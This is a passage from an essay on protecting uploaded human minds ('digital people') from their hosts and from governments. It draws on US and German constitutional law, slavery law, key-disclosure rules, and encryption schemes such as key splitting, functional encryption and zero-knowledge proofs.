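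| Moving to another host | Helps if someone outside can start the move | Helps little, because the old host may keep a copy |
| Law with inspection | Deters well if outsiders know that the person exists | Deters poorly, because copies are easy to hide |
| A universal guardian | Prevents both, if the guardian wants to | Stops other hosts, but the guardian can read everyone |

The law protects better against deletion, because people notice when someone they know stops answering. One commenter on Christiano's proposal suggested a trusted agency that regularly checks that everyone is running and punishes any host that can't produce a recent copy of each person in its care. Its inspectors could ask Ruth how long she had lived since their last visit. If a year had passed and she remembered three days, they would know that Daniel had paused her or slowed her down. They would have to bring their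 own equipment to question her on, since Daniel could change her answers if she were running on his.

If deleting Ruth would save a hosting company $10,000, and nine in ten disappearances are discovered, a penalty of just over $11,000 is enough to remove the profit. The hidden copy, which had a 1 percent chance of discovery, required a penalty of more than $100 million. But the agency can only look for people on its register, which won't include a copy that a thief made in secret.

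## How does privacy against a host differ from privacy against the state?

On 10 June 1993, nine days after Witham asked how an upload could keep its privacy, another subscriber to the cypherpunks list, Hal Finney, suggested encrypting the list's messages and letting people subscribe under aliases (*Re: Encrypting the list*, Finney, 1993). Finney had an account with CompuServe, whose computers held its customers' mail. He wanted subscribers to have what he called "local" privacy. "Local sysops and roots", the people who run a computer and can open any file on it, would be unable to read the mail or see who subscribed.

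Finney's message is about the operator of the machine, who was the closest equivalent to a host for someone with an email account, and doesn't mention governments. His longer-term goal was for everyone to encrypt all their mail and send it through anonymous remailers, which forward messages without revealing the sender. That would also hinder a government, so encryption's advocates already saw both threats and hoped to meet them with the same tools.

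The cypherpunks' own mailing list had a host. It ran on a machine belonging to John Gilmore, according to *The Cyphernomicon* (May, 1994), a long list of questions and answers about the group. This gave a few people some control over the list, much as the owner of a house has some control over a party there. They could presumably remove a subscriber, though May knew of no case where they had.

Ruth lives only on Daniel's server, so she has nowhere to go if he removes her. May expected threats of force, "by governments or by others", to fail once people could deal with each other untraceably and withdraw whenever they liked. Neither condition holds for Ruth, since Daniel knows exactly where she is and she can't withdraw without his help.

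### Where the two threats differ

| | Government | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Has to get into the machine or make someone open it | Already has it |
| What the access allows | Mainly learning things | Learning things, and changing or hurting the person |
| Constitutional rights | Bind it | Mostly don't bind a private host |
| Leaving | Requires changing countries | Requires changing machines, which the host can refuse |
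| Protection | Can be both the threat and the protector | Can be restrained by a government |

The difficulty of gaining access to people's lives and records has given them practical protection from governments. Following a suspect for weeks used to take so many officers that the police rarely did it. Entering a house or demanding a company's records also involves other people, who may object or talk about it later. Daniel can look at Ruth's mind every night without officers or anyone's cooperation, and he pays only for the electricity.

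Governments can do worse things than learn secrets. But police who have tapped someone's phone still have to arrest that person before they can hurt them, and the person's family will notice that they have gone. Daniel, as Ruth's host, can read her mind and then change it from the same computer.

Leaving a country could be physically easy for a digital person like Ruth. At 100 gigabits per second, sending an emulation of 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes abroad would take about 29 to 58 hours. Ruth would arrive with all her memories, and she wouldn't need a visa to board a plane. But her host, Daniel, would have to send the file. If he refuses to let her change machines, he also stops her from leaving the country, even if its government is bad.

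### What American law might protect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search for evidence. In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception, known as the third-party doctrine. Under this doctrine, someone who voluntarily gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on, so they can't reasonably expect the government not to see it. The Court applied this reasoning to cheques and deposit slips at a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the phone numbers a man had dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

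Taken literally, the doctrine would leave a digital person with no privacy from the government. Ruth gives Daniel's machine every thought she has just by thinking it. The police could then ask Daniel for her whole mind without a warrant.

The Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained seven days of records showing which mobile phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because such records reveal far more about a person than a list of phone numbers does. It also reasoned that people don't "share" these records in the normal sense, because it is hard to live in modern society without a phone.

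On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court of the United States went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a credit union in Virginia was robbed, the police got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of it. The government argued that looking at about two hours of location data was not a search, especially as Okello Chatrie had chosen to switch on the feature that recorded it. The Court held by six votes to three that it was a search. The majority compared the data with emails, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as "his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

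Both reasons in *Carpenter* apply more strongly to a mind. Google recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day. If each step of an emulation covered a millisecond, Daniel could record 86.4 million complete states of Ruth's mind in a day of her life. She also has less choice than Chatrie did about sharing them, because he could have switched off the feature and gone on living. If an email on a company's server belongs to the person who wrote it, that person's memory of writing it presumably does too, even when it is stored on a host's server.

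No court has ruled on this, and lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) says courts are more likely to protect material the more it reveals about a person's activities or the more that person treats it as their own, but *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says there is serious doubt about whether the third-party doctrine still works for digital information. Even if Ruth's thoughts were protected, the police might not need a warrant for Daniel's business records, because how much electricity she used and whom she wrote to look much like the bank slips in *Miller* and the dialled numbers in *Smith*.

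Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have reached it through property law. Chatrie could view, edit, export and delete his location data, and Google had promised not to let others access it. Gorsuch therefore thought the data belonged to Chatrie, just as your car keys still belong to you after you hand them to a valet. Ruth would have a weak claim under this test. On an ordinary machine she can't export or delete her own file unless Daniel cooperates, so she has less control over her mind than Chatrie had over his location data. If the law regarded her as Daniel's software, the Fourth Amendment would protect Daniel's interest in her, and he could consent to a police search of her file.

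Even if courts recognise Ruth as a person and her thoughts as her own, the police could still read them with a valid warrant. If the warrant turned out to be invalid, her usual remedy would be to keep the evidence out of her trial, but this often fails when the police acted in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought Chatrie had virtually no chance of getting the evidence excluded, and NC Criminal Law agrees that the decision will probably do nothing for him. Even if it succeeded, excluding the evidence would be a poor remedy for Ruth because the police would already have read her thoughts.

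More importantly, the Fourth Amendment wouldn't stop Daniel from reading Ruth's mind out of curiosity. It covers a private person's search only if that person is acting for the government, as Google was when it searched its records on police orders.

Other American law does bind private people. MS Now's *The Supreme Court stood up for privacy*, an opinion piece, says that before 1890 people protected their privacy through property, contract and the law of confidences. Opening someone else's letter was a trespass, for example, and a banker who revealed a customer's accounts broke a contract. Ruth could sue Daniel on similar grounds if he had promised not to read her, but she would first have to find out that he had read her and then get a message to a lawyer without him blocking it.

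### A right to a computer that nobody has tampered with

German law protects the integrity of people's computers as well as the secrets on them. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia secretly search computers over the internet. Existing rights covered messages in transit, people's homes and particular pieces of personal data. The judges thought this left a gap, because someone who gets into a whole computer may find enough to build a complete profile of its user. They therefore recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems.

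The word "integrity" matters for a digital person. Under the 2008 judgment, breaking into a system so that outsiders can use its functions or stored contents interferes with the right, because this is the decisive step towards spying on the system or manipulating it. A government could therefore violate the right before it reads any files. This protection comes closer than the Fourth Amendment does to a rule against editing someone's mind.

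Despite this right, the government may secretly enter a computer if specific facts point to an impending danger to something exceptionally important, such as someone's life or the foundations of the country. It normally needs a judge's approval. The Federal Constitutional Court also considered an intrusion more serious if it gets around encryption, because this defeats the precautions people took to protect themselves. If Ruth encrypted her mind, she would have a stronger legal argument against surveillance as well as a technical barrier.

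But the 2008 judgment protects people only in systems they regard as their own and can legitimately expect to control, alone or with others they have authorised. Ruth has almost no control over Daniel's server. On a strict reading, a person's claim to protection weakens as the host allows them less control.

Later decisions make this reading less likely. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) extended the right to personal data on other people's servers if the user can reasonably expect it to stay confidential. The Federal Constitutional Court (2025) described the right as protecting systems that people use as their own. Ruth uses Daniel's server, but she is herself the data on it, and these cases were about people who had stored data on a computer.

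German law also recognises a core of private life that the government may not enter for any reason. The 2008 judgment places emotions, reflections and highly personal experiences in this core. On an ordinary computer, a diary and some photographs might fall within it. Ruth's state S contains little besides such material, so it seems the government could never lawfully read it.

The procedure gives weaker protection than the principle. Automated searches can't always recognise private files in advance, so the judges allowed accidental collection of such files, provided investigators delete them promptly and don't use them. This works tolerably well for a diary, but if investigators had copied Ruth and run the copy to find out what she knew, deleting the copy could kill someone.

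### Freedom of thought

Human rights treaties protect thought in similarly absolute terms. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, but may not restrict thought itself, even in an emergency. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows limits only on the outward expression of religion or belief. In *German constitutional court creates new fundamental right to digital privacy* (2008), the Chaos Computer Club welcomed the 2008 judgment as a decision that freedom of thought also covers ideas stored on a computer.

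Governments have found this promise fairly easy to keep, because they couldn't read or rewrite thoughts. They could punish a heretic for speaking, but they had to guess what silent people believed. With a digital person, someone would have to decide exactly where thought ends and expression begins.

The formula for a digital person suggests that everything in S[t] is thought and only the output is expression. Daniel's machine would then be full of thoughts that no government could interfere with, while Ruth's letters would have the ordinary protection of letters. A secure home also separates S[t] from the output.

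A rule like this could also forbid a government from editing Ruth to change her mind. But the treaties are agreements between governments, so an absolute right to freedom of thought does not restrict Daniel unless governments must also protect people from one another.

### Governments that must protect people from one another

European courts have held that governments do have such duties. Ukraine lost a case after a private employer obtained data about a worker's phone from the phone company. The Ukrainian courts had sided with the employer, partly because it owned the phone number. According to Solicitors Journal's *Guyvan v Ukraine*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a government must secure respect for private life even between private parties. The ruling suggests that Daniel's ownership of his server wouldn't settle a similar dispute.

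Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a similar duty to computers in its *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021). Police in Baden-Württemberg could legally intercept messages by breaking into devices, including through flaws the manufacturers didn't know about. The complainants objected that this gave the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, which would leave everyone exposed to criminals.

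The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible but agreed that the government must help protect computer users from attackers. People can't defend themselves against a flaw they don't know about. An attacker who gets in can spy on them, manipulate their data or blackmail them by threatening to destroy it. An authority that discovers a flaw must weigh the danger to the public against the value of using it, and must tell the manufacturer unless that value is greater.

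Suppose the police find a flaw in the type of chip that stops Daniel from reading Ruth's mind. They might lawfully keep it secret so that they can use it against terrorists who run on the same chips. If Daniel then finds the flaw himself, he can read Ruth's mind because the police, who are meant to protect her, didn't report it.

### Why slavery law may fit better than privacy law

Daniel can wrong Ruth without violating her privacy. He could sell her encrypted file to a stranger, make a hundred copies of her or delete her, all without learning anything about her.

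Slavery law deals with this sort of power directly. The 1926 Slavery Convention, quoted in E-lawresources' *Article 4 European Convention on Human Rights*, defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". A host who sold, lent, copied or destroyed a digital person, as owners do with files, would meet this definition even if he had never looked inside the file.

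Bans on slavery also bind private people. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution states that slavery shall not "exist within the United States", so it applies whether the slave's owner is a government or a private host. This is unusual, because most of the Constitution restrains only governments.

The leading European case is that of Siwa-Akofa Siliadin, who came to France from Togo at 15. ITCILO's *Siliadin v. France* recounts that a family confiscated her passport and made her work in their home fifteen hours a day, seven days a week, for several years without pay. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found that this was servitude and that French criminal law had failed to protect her. The court's *Article 4 Domestic servitude* defines servitude as an obligation, imposed by coercion, to provide one's services.

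Besides not keeping slaves themselves, European governments must pass laws against slavery and servitude, take practical steps to protect people, and investigate suspected cases, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 4 of the Convention*. These duties apply even when the abuse happens on private property. In 2026 the court was still deciding such cases, including a Latvian woman's complaint about forced work on a dairy farm.

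Slavery law would need some changes to suit digital people. Siliadin told a neighbour, who alerted an anti-slavery group, but Ruth can reach other people only if Daniel connects her to them. A court can free a biological slave by ordering everyone to leave her alone, but if it ordered Daniel to leave Ruth alone and he switched off the server, she would stop running. The court would have to give her a machine or order Daniel to keep the server running until she could move.

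A ban on slavery would also miss some abuses. A host who secretly read someone's mind but never sold, copied or used her might not break it. Daniel, who has behaved well for forty years, may not count as exercising an owner's powers, though he has them. The republican objection applies even to power he never uses, so it goes further than slavery law. Ruth would therefore want privacy law as well, but a ban on slavery addresses a host's power more directly, because it concerns what one person may do with another rather than what they may know.

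### When a government orders a host to hand over a mind

Suppose the police think Ruth witnessed a murder on Tuesday. They get a warrant and order Daniel to give them her file. A warrant has to describe what the police may look for, and this one covers only what she saw on Tuesday. But nobody knows how to find one memory in a file of that size, so the police would have to either search the rest of it or run a copy of her and ask.

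Running a copy of a digital person goes beyond a search for existing information, because questioning the copy produces statements that nobody had made before. The copy would presumably be a witness or suspect in her own right, entitled to ask for a lawyer and refuse to answer. If the police rewound her to an earlier state whenever she refused, she would have those rights in every interrogation but never benefit from them. Legislators who allowed the seizure of a digital person's file would therefore need to decide separately whether anyone may run it.

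A host can also resist the police. The warrant in *Chatrie* let officers ask for more data about phones near the robbery without going back to the judge. They first asked for it on all 19 phones, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that they settled for nine only because Google insisted. Google was a check on the government, though not a very dependable one. Daniel may be less likely to resist, because he has no legal department and may be more afraid of the police than Google is.

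If Ruth is encrypted, Daniel can hand over everything he has without exposing her. Google put itself in a similar position in July 2025, when it moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices. It told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer warrants of the kind used in *Chatrie*. To read Ruth's data, the police would have to get her key from Clara or get the chip's maker to help break the seal. Ruth could make this harder by choosing a keyholder in a different country from her host, so that one government couldn't compel both. But the police could still order Daniel to pause her, and encryption wouldn't prevent him from obeying.

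### When the government is the host

Governments might host convicts, soldiers or people too poor to rent a machine. In one respect these people would be better off than Ruth, because constitutional rights would apply to everything their host did. A guard who read a prisoner's mind without authority would violate the Fourth Amendment, but Daniel would not violate it by reading Ruth's.

A digital person hosted by the government would be worse off in most other respects. The government would have a host's access as well as its own police and courts. No company like Google would stand between the person and the investigators, and the person couldn't move to a competitor. A judge could still forbid officials to look, but the officials would run the machine that held the evidence of whether they had obeyed.

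A government at least has more responsibility for someone it holds in custody. In March 2026 the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of a Moldovan prisoner whose fellow inmates treated him as an outcast, humiliated him and forced him to work. The court's *Article 4* lists the authorities' failure to protect him as part of the case. A government that ran a prison for digital people would likewise have to protect them from each other, and from guards acting on their own.

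The ban on slavery protects a digital person less against the state than against a private host, because the Thirteenth Amendment makes an exception for forced labour as punishment for a crime. Convicting a biological person produces at most one prisoner who can be forced to work, but a government could copy a convicted digital person a thousand times and claim that the conviction covers every copy. It might even try this with a snapshot taken before the crime.

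Encryption could be especially useful when the state hosts a digital prisoner, because somebody outside the government could hold the key while the prison service supplied the electricity and the processor. Officials would still decide whether the prisoner ran, but they couldn't read or secretly edit her mind just by operating the machine.

### When a court orders a mind to reveal its key

Suppose Ruth runs under homomorphic encryption and has memorised the secret key, and a court orders her to reveal it. The Fifth Amendment bars the US government from forcing people to testify against themselves in criminal cases. Judges have long distinguished surrendering the key to a strongbox, which a suspect may have to do, from revealing the combination to a safe, which requires the suspect to disclose the contents of their mind.

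American courts disagree about whether a suspect can be forced to reveal a password. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2019 that a suspect didn't have to, while New Jersey's ruled in 2020 that a suspect did. In Britain, a law passed in 2000 lets the authorities demand the key to encrypted data. Refusing can mean up to two years in prison, or five in cases that involve national security or child indecency.

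The distinction between seizing a strongbox and asking someone for the combination to a safe does not hold for an unencrypted digital person. Her memory of the combination is in a file, which the police can seize like a strongbox and run until they get the combination. Encryption restores the distinction, because the court then has to ask her for the combination and she can refuse.

Ruth's refusal would also deserve more respect than a biological suspect's, because she would be giving up every thought that left a trace in her state, while a suspect who gives up a password reveals the contents of a phone. It is hard to see how a court could order this if freedom of thought is absolute. A narrower order, to answer a question or produce a particular letter, would treat her like other witnesses.

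It isn't clear how a court would punish her either. If she could pause herself, a two-year sentence for contempt might pass in an instant for her, even if the court had her imprisoned in a sealed home with no visitors. The court could threaten to have Daniel delete her, but that would mean killing her for keeping a secret.

In Christiano's secure home, the key is inside the obfuscated program, and if the people who made it destroyed their copies, nobody knows it. Ruth could still disclose her mind if the home let her inspect her own code and send it out. But if she had given up that ability as a protection against con artists, she couldn't obey the court. Courts don't generally jail people for failing to do what they can't do, so a government that wanted access would have to outlaw such homes before anyone moved into them.

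### Is the case for encryption stronger against a host?

The best reason to think privacy is easier to justify against a host than against the state is that encryption takes little of value from a host. Suppose Daniel hosts Ruth, a digital person. He may want to look inside her mind to repair a fault, but he can usually leave that to someone she chooses. He has no right to anything else he could gain by reading her mind. The police, however, sometimes have a good reason to look. Somebody on an encrypted machine might be holding a hundred stolen copies of Ruth, and the encryption that protects her from Daniel would also protect that person from a search.

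Governments leave more evidence of what they do than hosts do. In a country with working courts, an officer who wants to read someone's mind has to persuade a judge to allow it, and may later have to explain it in public. A host doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the digital person may not remember what the host did.

The best argument on the other side is that Ruth has other ways to deal with a bad host. She could buy a machine, move in with her friends or ask a court to free her. Most of these depend on a government that will enforce contracts and punish kidnappers. If the government becomes hostile to digital people, the courts and inspectors that might have saved her from Daniel will be working for the people she fears, but encryption will still work without the government's permission.

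A government can also corrupt every host at once, so Ruth gains very little from changing hosts within one country. With three independent hosts, the chance that all of them become corrupt in the same year can be as low as one in a million. If all three are in a country whose government has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupt and ordering every host to cooperate, the chance rises to about one in a hundred.

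This argument overstates what encryption could do for Clara. A hostile government can arrest her, order chip makers to build in a way past the seal, ban encrypted execution, and cut the power to every sealed machine in the country. Daniel could only cut the power to his own machine. Encryption is most needed against a bad government, because people have little other protection left, but it is also most likely to fail there unless they have set it up in advance and put the keys beyond that government's reach.

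A digital person who rents a machine in a country with independent courts has more reason to use encryption against the host than against the government. The host has complete access and little chance of getting caught if it abuses that access, while the government has to go through a legal process. For digital people who own the machines they run on, the government is the main threat, because they have no other host to hide from. Under a government that ignores its own courts, the difference between the two threats mostly disappears, since any host can quickly become the government's agent.

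## Can a mind hidden from its host still be protected by outsiders?

Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a short blog post, suggests encrypted consciousness as a defence against "hell simulations", in which someone runs conscious programs to make them suffer. But if the torturer holds the key, the same encryption that keeps Daniel out of Ruth's mind could hide the victim from the police and anyone else who might help.

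Some people would probably torture digital minds in secret if they could. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people who enjoy putting characters written by language models through gory scenes are already easy to find online. In response to the objection that anyone can already torture an animal in secret, the post argues that someone could design a digital mind to suffer far more than any animal can. Preventing such torture completely seems to require intensive monitoring of private computers, which would threaten privacy and concentrate power.

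The cryptographer Rogaway (2015) wrote that cryptography "rearranges power". Whether encryption helps a digital person depends on who holds the key and who is denied access.

### The same machine with the key in different hands

Suppose Ruth lives in a secure home on Daniel's server. The secret key is inside the sealed program, and the people who prepared the program destroyed their copies of the key, so only Ruth decides what leaves the home. Victor uses the same model of server, cipher and home software to run Tom, an emulation he stole. But Victor sealed Tom himself and kept a copy of the key. He can decrypt Tom's state, hurt or edit him, then encrypt and sign the result, and the program will accept it.

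The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) compares homomorphic encryption to a locked box with gloves built into it. Anyone can use the gloves to handle what is inside, but only someone with the key can open the box and see it. If these two homes are such boxes, Ruth has her key inside with her, and Victor holds Tom's.

An inspector who visits both machines would find the same things:

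| What the inspector finds | Explanation on Daniel's server | Explanation on Victor's server |
|---|---|---|
| An unreadable file of about two petabytes | Ruth and her home | Tom and his prison |
| Steady use of electricity | Ruth is going about her day | Victor is torturing Tom |
| An owner who says he can't open the file | Daniel is telling the truth | Victor is lying |
| A signed letter asking the inspector to leave | Ruth wrote it | Victor wrote it and signed it with his copy of the key |
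| Correct answers about the resident's childhood | Ruth remembers | Victor got the answers from a copy of Tom |

A live conversation might not help either. Victor can hold back each of Tom's replies, and if Tom asks for help, Victor can rewind him and try again. If Tom runs a thousand times faster than a biological person, a two-second pause gives Victor about half an hour of Tom's time to get a cheerful answer.

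Tom might even sincerely tell the inspector that nobody can read his mind and be wrong, because Victor could be running him in an imitation of a sealed home. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) describes a similar trick, in which simulators defeat their captives' encryption by sending the data to a circuit that doesn't encrypt it.

The inspector's best evidence is therefore outside the encrypted file. She might find the memory stick, or a friend of Tom's who knows that he never agreed to live with Victor. She has less chance if Victor rents a machine from a cloud company and keeps the key at home. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that cloud customers want assurance that the company isn't stealing their intellectual property, and that protecting customers in this way makes it harder to monitor what they run.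 A cloud company that offered this protection could host Tom without knowing that he existed.

### Four arrangements

Outsiders could have no access to a sealed mind, or they could have access through a guardian, through a group or through checks on the machine alone. The comparison below is analysis, not a published proposal:

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Who gains power | When it fails |
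|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | The host and everyone else outside | The resident, including over anyone else in the home | The resident is too ill or confused to ask for help |
| A guardian chosen by the resident | The host, and illness that the resident can't report | The guardian | Someone bribes, threatens or deceives the guardian |
| A key split among several people | The host and any single dishonest keyholder | Any group large enough to use the key | Keyholders collude, or too many lose their shares |
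| Inspection of the machine and its program | A host who runs a program without the required protections | Whoever approves the programs | The resident suffers in an approved program, or nobody finds the machine |

With no outside access, Ruth can still write to the police if Daniel delivers her letters. She also keeps all her thoughts private, which matters even if outsiders mean well. Bradley and Saad compare the constant monitoring of Emma, their fictional emulation, to life under an extreme totalitarian regime.

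But a sealed home could also hide crimes committed by its resident. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". They conclude that protective rules may have to reach an AI's private thoughts. Ruth could commit a similar crime by running a captive on the computers in her home, and outsiders couldn't get in to rescue the captive because of the same key that protects her from Daniel.

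### A guardian with a key

Suppose Ruth gives her sister Clara a second key before anyone seals the home. If Ruth stops writing, Clara can get the file from Daniel, open it and find out what is wrong.

Clara now has part of a host's old power. Anyone who had the file and could bribe or threaten Clara could do anything to Ruth that Daniel could do before. If Ruth stops trusting Clara, she can have the home encrypt her future states with a new key, but Clara's key will still open every old copy.

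Ruth often doesn't need a guardian with this much power. She could send Clara an encrypted letter of the same length every week, whether or not she had anything to report. Daniel couldn't tell which letter asked for help, so he would have to deliver them all or stop them all, and Clara would notice if they stopped.

The letters don't help if Ruth is too ill to write. For that, Clara could use functional encryption, a method that lets someone learn one particular fact about encrypted data. Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, describes how it works. The owner of a master key chooses a function f and makes a special key, k_f. Anyone with k_f can compute f(S) from an encrypted S, and gets the answer unencrypted, but learns nothing else about S. One possible function for Ruth is:

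f(S) = 1 if her brain has been in seizure for the past hour, and 0 otherwise

Clara would learn about a seizure without learning what Ruth thinks of her. The function should also give the number of the current step, so that Daniel can't keep showing Clara a healthy file from last month. Garfinkel compares this kind of limited search to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports explosives and reveals nothing else about what is in the bag.

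The protection depends on who can choose the function. If Clara had the master key, she could make a key for any yes-or-no question, and 256 questions would be enough to extract a 256-bit password. Ruth would have to choose the permitted functions in advance and then destroy the master key or keep it inside the home.

Nobody can write a function for every problem in advance, so Ruth might prefer a person's judgement. In *Bits Of Secrets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines two emulations who want to settle a question without revealing their secrets. They put copies of themselves in an isolated box, where one explains everything to the other. The box outputs a single "yes" or "no", and someone then erases it with both copies inside. Similarly, a copy of a doctor could examine a copy of Ruth in such a box and report only whether she needed help.

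Hanson notes that the length of the conversation could leak information, so the box should always run for a standard time. One copy might also threaten to hurt the other's original unless that copy gave the right answer, so Hanson suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void. Ruth would also have to accept that the box creates and then erases a copy of her.

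### Splitting the key

Secret sharing divides a key into pieces, called shares, so that a few of them together reveal the key but a smaller number reveal nothing. A straight line shows how. Suppose Ruth's key is the number 7. She picks a second number at random, say 4, and draws the line:

y = 7 + 4x

She gives one friend the point (1, 11), another (2, 15) and a third (3, 19). Any two friends can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses x = 0 at 7. One friend alone can't find the key, because a line through a single point could cross x = 0 at any value. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders. Ruth would use a parabola to require three friends instead of two.

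The number of shares required to open Ruth's mind affects both the risk of corruption and the risk of loss. Suppose she gives shares to five friends, and that over ten years each has a 10 percent chance of turning corrupt and, separately, a 10 percent chance of losing their share. If any one share is enough, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one friend can betray her. If all five are needed, betrayal is very unlikely, but there is a 41 percent chance that the key is gone because someone has lost a share. Requiring three of the five reduces each risk to about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single guardian holding the whole key.

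These figures assume that the friends fail independently. If all five live in one country, its government might compel them all. They could also secretly combine their shares, and Ruth would have no way to detect it. Garfinkel calls such collusion the most obvious security problem for systems that compute on shares.

The friends could avoid ever assembling the key by using secure multiparty computation, which lets several people calculate a joint result while each keeps their own input secret. They could then find out whether Ruth was having a seizure without giving any of them the ability to open her mind. In some versions, one honest participant is enough to keep the data private. But if a version needs every share, one missing friend can block the answer. According to Garfinkel, the best methods in 2021 made training an AI system about a thousand times more expensive. Ruth's friends might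 be able to afford that increase for one short medical question a week, but not for running her whole mind.

### When nobody has the key

Garfinkel notes that people who lose the private key to their cryptocurrency can never spend it, because no bank can reset the key for them. The effect of a lost key on a digital person would depend on how the encryption works.

If Ruth runs on a trusted chip that holds the only key, and the chip breaks, nobody can run her again. She is in effect dead, even if Daniel has a perfect copy of her file. In Christiano's secure home, the key is inside the program that runs her, so anyone with copies of the program and her file can keep her alive. If a guardian lost their spare key, she would lose only the guardian's help.

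Under homomorphic encryption, Ruth could go on living after Clara lost the only secret key, because Daniel's machine doesn't need it to compute the next step. Clara could still send Ruth letters, because encrypting them takes only the public key, but neither she nor anyone else could ever read Ruth's replies.

Daniel would then have to decide whether to keep paying for the electricity. If Ruth is content, switching her off kills someone who wants to live. If she is in agony, leaving her on could prolong the agony for as long as the machine lasts. Clara could send encrypted signals that ought to feel pleasant, but she would be guessing what Ruth needed.

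Spare shares of the key make this much less likely. They also give more people a way into Ruth's mind, so she has to weigh the risk of losing the key against the risk of someone misusing it.

### Inspecting the program and not the mind

Outsiders could also check that a machine is running an approved home without looking at the resident. If the home runs on a trusted chip, an attestation can identify the program. Without such a chip, the host could prove which program is running with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

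In Garfinkel's example, Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket and announces how many it will hold after she pours in either cup. Bob chooses a cup, she pours it in, and he counts the balls in the bucket. If the cups were unequal, her announcement could be right for only one of them, so Bob would have at least an even chance of catching her. If they repeat this 20 times, with a new secret number in the bucket each time, Alice has only about one chance in a million of getting away with a lie.

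Mathematical proofs can do the same for a step of computation. In Ruth's case, the proof would show that the new sealed file came from running the approved home correctly for one step from the last sealed file, with no input except the listed messages. Checking this directly would require the secret key and Ruth's readable state. A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector check it without either, though someone or something with access to both, such as the sealed program, has to produce the proof.

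Protection would depend on what an approved program had to contain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. An approved home could include a weekly letter to an inspector, a way to refuse work and a way to request a new host. It could also limit memory to make it harder for a resident to hide captives. A ten-terabyte limit would leave room for a comfortable house but not for another human mind, though five or more emulated mice would still fit.

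A proof about the program wouldn't show that Ruth is happy. She might be lonely, grieving or terrified by Daniel's letters while every step of the program runs correctly. If someone tortured or brainwashed her before sealing the home, the proof would cover only what happened afterwards. She might have an alarm but no longer want to use it.

An inspector could ask for a proof about Ruth's welfare if somebody wrote a program that measured it. But when victims are rare, even a good program would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it is right 99 percent of the time, and 100 of a million residents are captives. It would find 99 of them and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Garfinkel makes a similar point about using software to detect rare crimes such as terrorism.

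Victor could also pass the inspection. Keeping a copy of the key doesn't change the program, so he could run one Tom correctly in the approved home and torture copies of him on another machine. A chip that creates the key itself and never releases it would stop him from opening that Tom's sealed file. But Victor stole Tom, so he still has an unencrypted copy, and the inspector can't rule that out. Garfinkel notes that it is similarly difficult to prove that a banned material exists nowhere in a country.

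The proofs have weaknesses too. Some efficient kinds need a group of people to set them up, and the setup produces secret data known as "toxic waste". Anyone who kept this data could forge proofs. Another kind avoids this problem, but in 2018 its proofs were about a thousand times larger. Inspectors could rely on chips instead, but attackers have broken many designs for secure hardware. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* suggests open designs from several manufacturers, with independent inspection.

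Whoever approves the programs would have power over every resident. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky observes that controls built into a virtual world could entrench an authoritarian government or permanently protect people's rights. An official could approve only homes with a hidden way in, or homes that silently discard certain letters. Publishing the code would help, because Ruth's friends could read it before she moved in.

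### Suspicion of people who refuse

If these proofs became easy to produce, people might suspect anyone who didn't provide one. Residents of the best homes would offer proofs first, and the average home without a proof would then look worse. That would push the next-best residents to offer proofs too, until almost everyone who still refused had something terrible to hide. An inspector could then concentrate on the few machines like Victor's.

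This reasoning holds only if a proof is easy to produce, reveals nothing that an innocent person would want to keep secret, and is up to the person inside to provide. Tom can't offer a proof if Victor won't let him, so suspicion of Victor should not be a reason to punish Tom by deleting the file. Narula (2025), writing about financial privacy, argues that using privacy tools "cannot be treated as a red flag" and should become normal. This seems right for people who merely encrypt their minds, but less convincing for a host who won't show which program he is running, if he could do so without revealing anything about the person inside.

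### Should anyone have a way in?

The case for leaving some access open is that a sealed person may be unable to ask for help. If Ruth's mind broke down and left her in constant terror, she could suffer for centuries while the home worked perfectly, and her friends would ordinarily take her silence to mean that she wanted to be left alone. Firefighters can break down the locked door of a burning house, but nobody can break into a well-made secure home, so any means of rescue has to be set up before the home is sealed.

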